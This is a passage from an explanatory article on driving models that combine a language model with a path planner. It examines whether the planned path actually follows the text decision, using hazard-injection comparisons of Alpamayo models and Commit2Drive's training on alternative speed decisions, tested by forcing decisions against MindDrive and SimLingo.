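| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The ratio of 7.6% to 4.6% is about 1.6, but that is five successes against three in 66 scenes, a difference that could easily be chance. The path results are somewhat stronger, with about 21 appropriate reactions against 10 for Alpamayo-1.5, but the two planners differ in much more than Pinocchio. The planner trained for accuracy alone is the fairer comparison, and it had about 16 appropriate reactions.

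The last column is also close to the 5.8% of scenes in which both text and path would respond if they did so independently, at 18.2% and 31.8%. That is about four of the 66 scenes. This is only a rough benchmark because Gemini scored the combination separately, but there is little sign that the path reacted because the text had named the hazard.

Like removing an object, adding a hazard to the image can't show that the text carried the information to the path.

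### Training the path on decisions the driver didn't make

Zhang and colleagues built Commit2Drive from MindDrive, the model whose speed tokens often contradicted its plans. They explain that a planner can ignore a stated decision it receives as input because recordings of expert driving pair each scene with only one decision, which the scene determines. The planner can therefore copy the expert from the images alone, and nothing in training specifies what it should do if the decision were different.

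Their remedy is to show the planner the same scene with several decisions, each with its own correct path. They keep the expert's route and change the speed along it. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, their formulas give these targets for the alternatives to the expert's own driving:

| Decision | Speed after 3 s | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 m/s | 12.4 m |
| Slow | 7 m/s | 24.8 m |
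| Keep speed | 10 m/s | 30.0 m |
| Accelerate | 11.5 m/s | 32.6 m |

A planner that ignored the decision would give the same answer to all four. The best single answer would miss the correct distance by more than 6 m on average, so the training loss stays high until the planner uses the decision. A matching reward doesn't require the planner to use the decision, because one path and one sentence that fits it are enough to earn the reward.

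The researchers drop alternatives that would hit another road user in the recording or break a rule, such as keeping speed towards a nearby red light. This prevents the planner from training on maneuvers that would be unsafe in that scene.

The design also restricts how the language model's text can affect the planned path. The language model outputs one of the four decisions with a target value, such as stopping within 16 m, and a small lookup network converts this into a code for the planner. The code contains nothing else from the language model, so it can't carry a hidden summary of the scene. However, the planner still has its own information from the images and has to learn not to let it override the code.

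### What happened when they changed the decision

Zhang and colleagues tested the result by forcing the decision to another value. Commit2Drive's path followed the forced decision on at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. A planner that ignored the decision would score about 25% if the experimenters forced each of the four decisions equally often, so MindDrive's score is only slightly above what no dependence would produce. Commit2Drive's paths for different decisions lay 8.38 m apart on average, while MindDrive's candidate paths ended only 0.51 m apart.

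Agreement also improved. The stated decision differed from the plan on 1.8% of frames over ten simulated routes. In a separate comparison of design choices, the mismatch rate was 2.0% for the full method and 25.0% when training used only the expert's decision, without alternatives. The path also followed forced decisions far less often when the alternatives were left out. Unlike a comparison of the two Alpamayo models, this one isolates the effect of the training data, and it is good evidence that training on alternatives makes the path depend on the stated decision.

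Driving performance improved less clearly. Commit2Drive successfully completed 55.91% of the benchmark's 220 routes. MindDrive completed 46.59% when Zhang and colleagues ran it on their own hardware, but its published figure is 55.09%. They describe the margin over the baseline as small.

Training a driving model to follow one kind of text doesn't guarantee that it will follow another. SimLingo's developers also trained it on alternative futures, but they paired those futures with outside instructions. In intervention tests by Zhang and colleagues, SimLingo's path followed an explicit instruction on nearly all frames, but followed its own commentary far less often when they forced the commentary to a different decision. Developers have to pair the alternative futures with the kind of text whose influence they want to increase.

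In Commit2Drive, the planner depends on the language model's decision only for speed. The navigation command sets the direction, and the researchers left that part of the planner unchanged. A planner that follows 99% of forced speed decisions will probably follow mistaken ones too, which is the drawback of faithfulness that the Uber experiments showed. The main protection is a list of facts from the model's own detectors, such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego", which the language model receives before it decides. If the detectors miss a pedestrian, the list won't include that pedestrian.

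The intervention also doesn't test whether the model chose "slow down" because of the pedestrian named in the facts. It shows only that "slow down" controls the path. An experimenter could test the reason by deleting the pedestrian from the list of facts, leaving the images unchanged, and seeing whether the model still decides to slow down.
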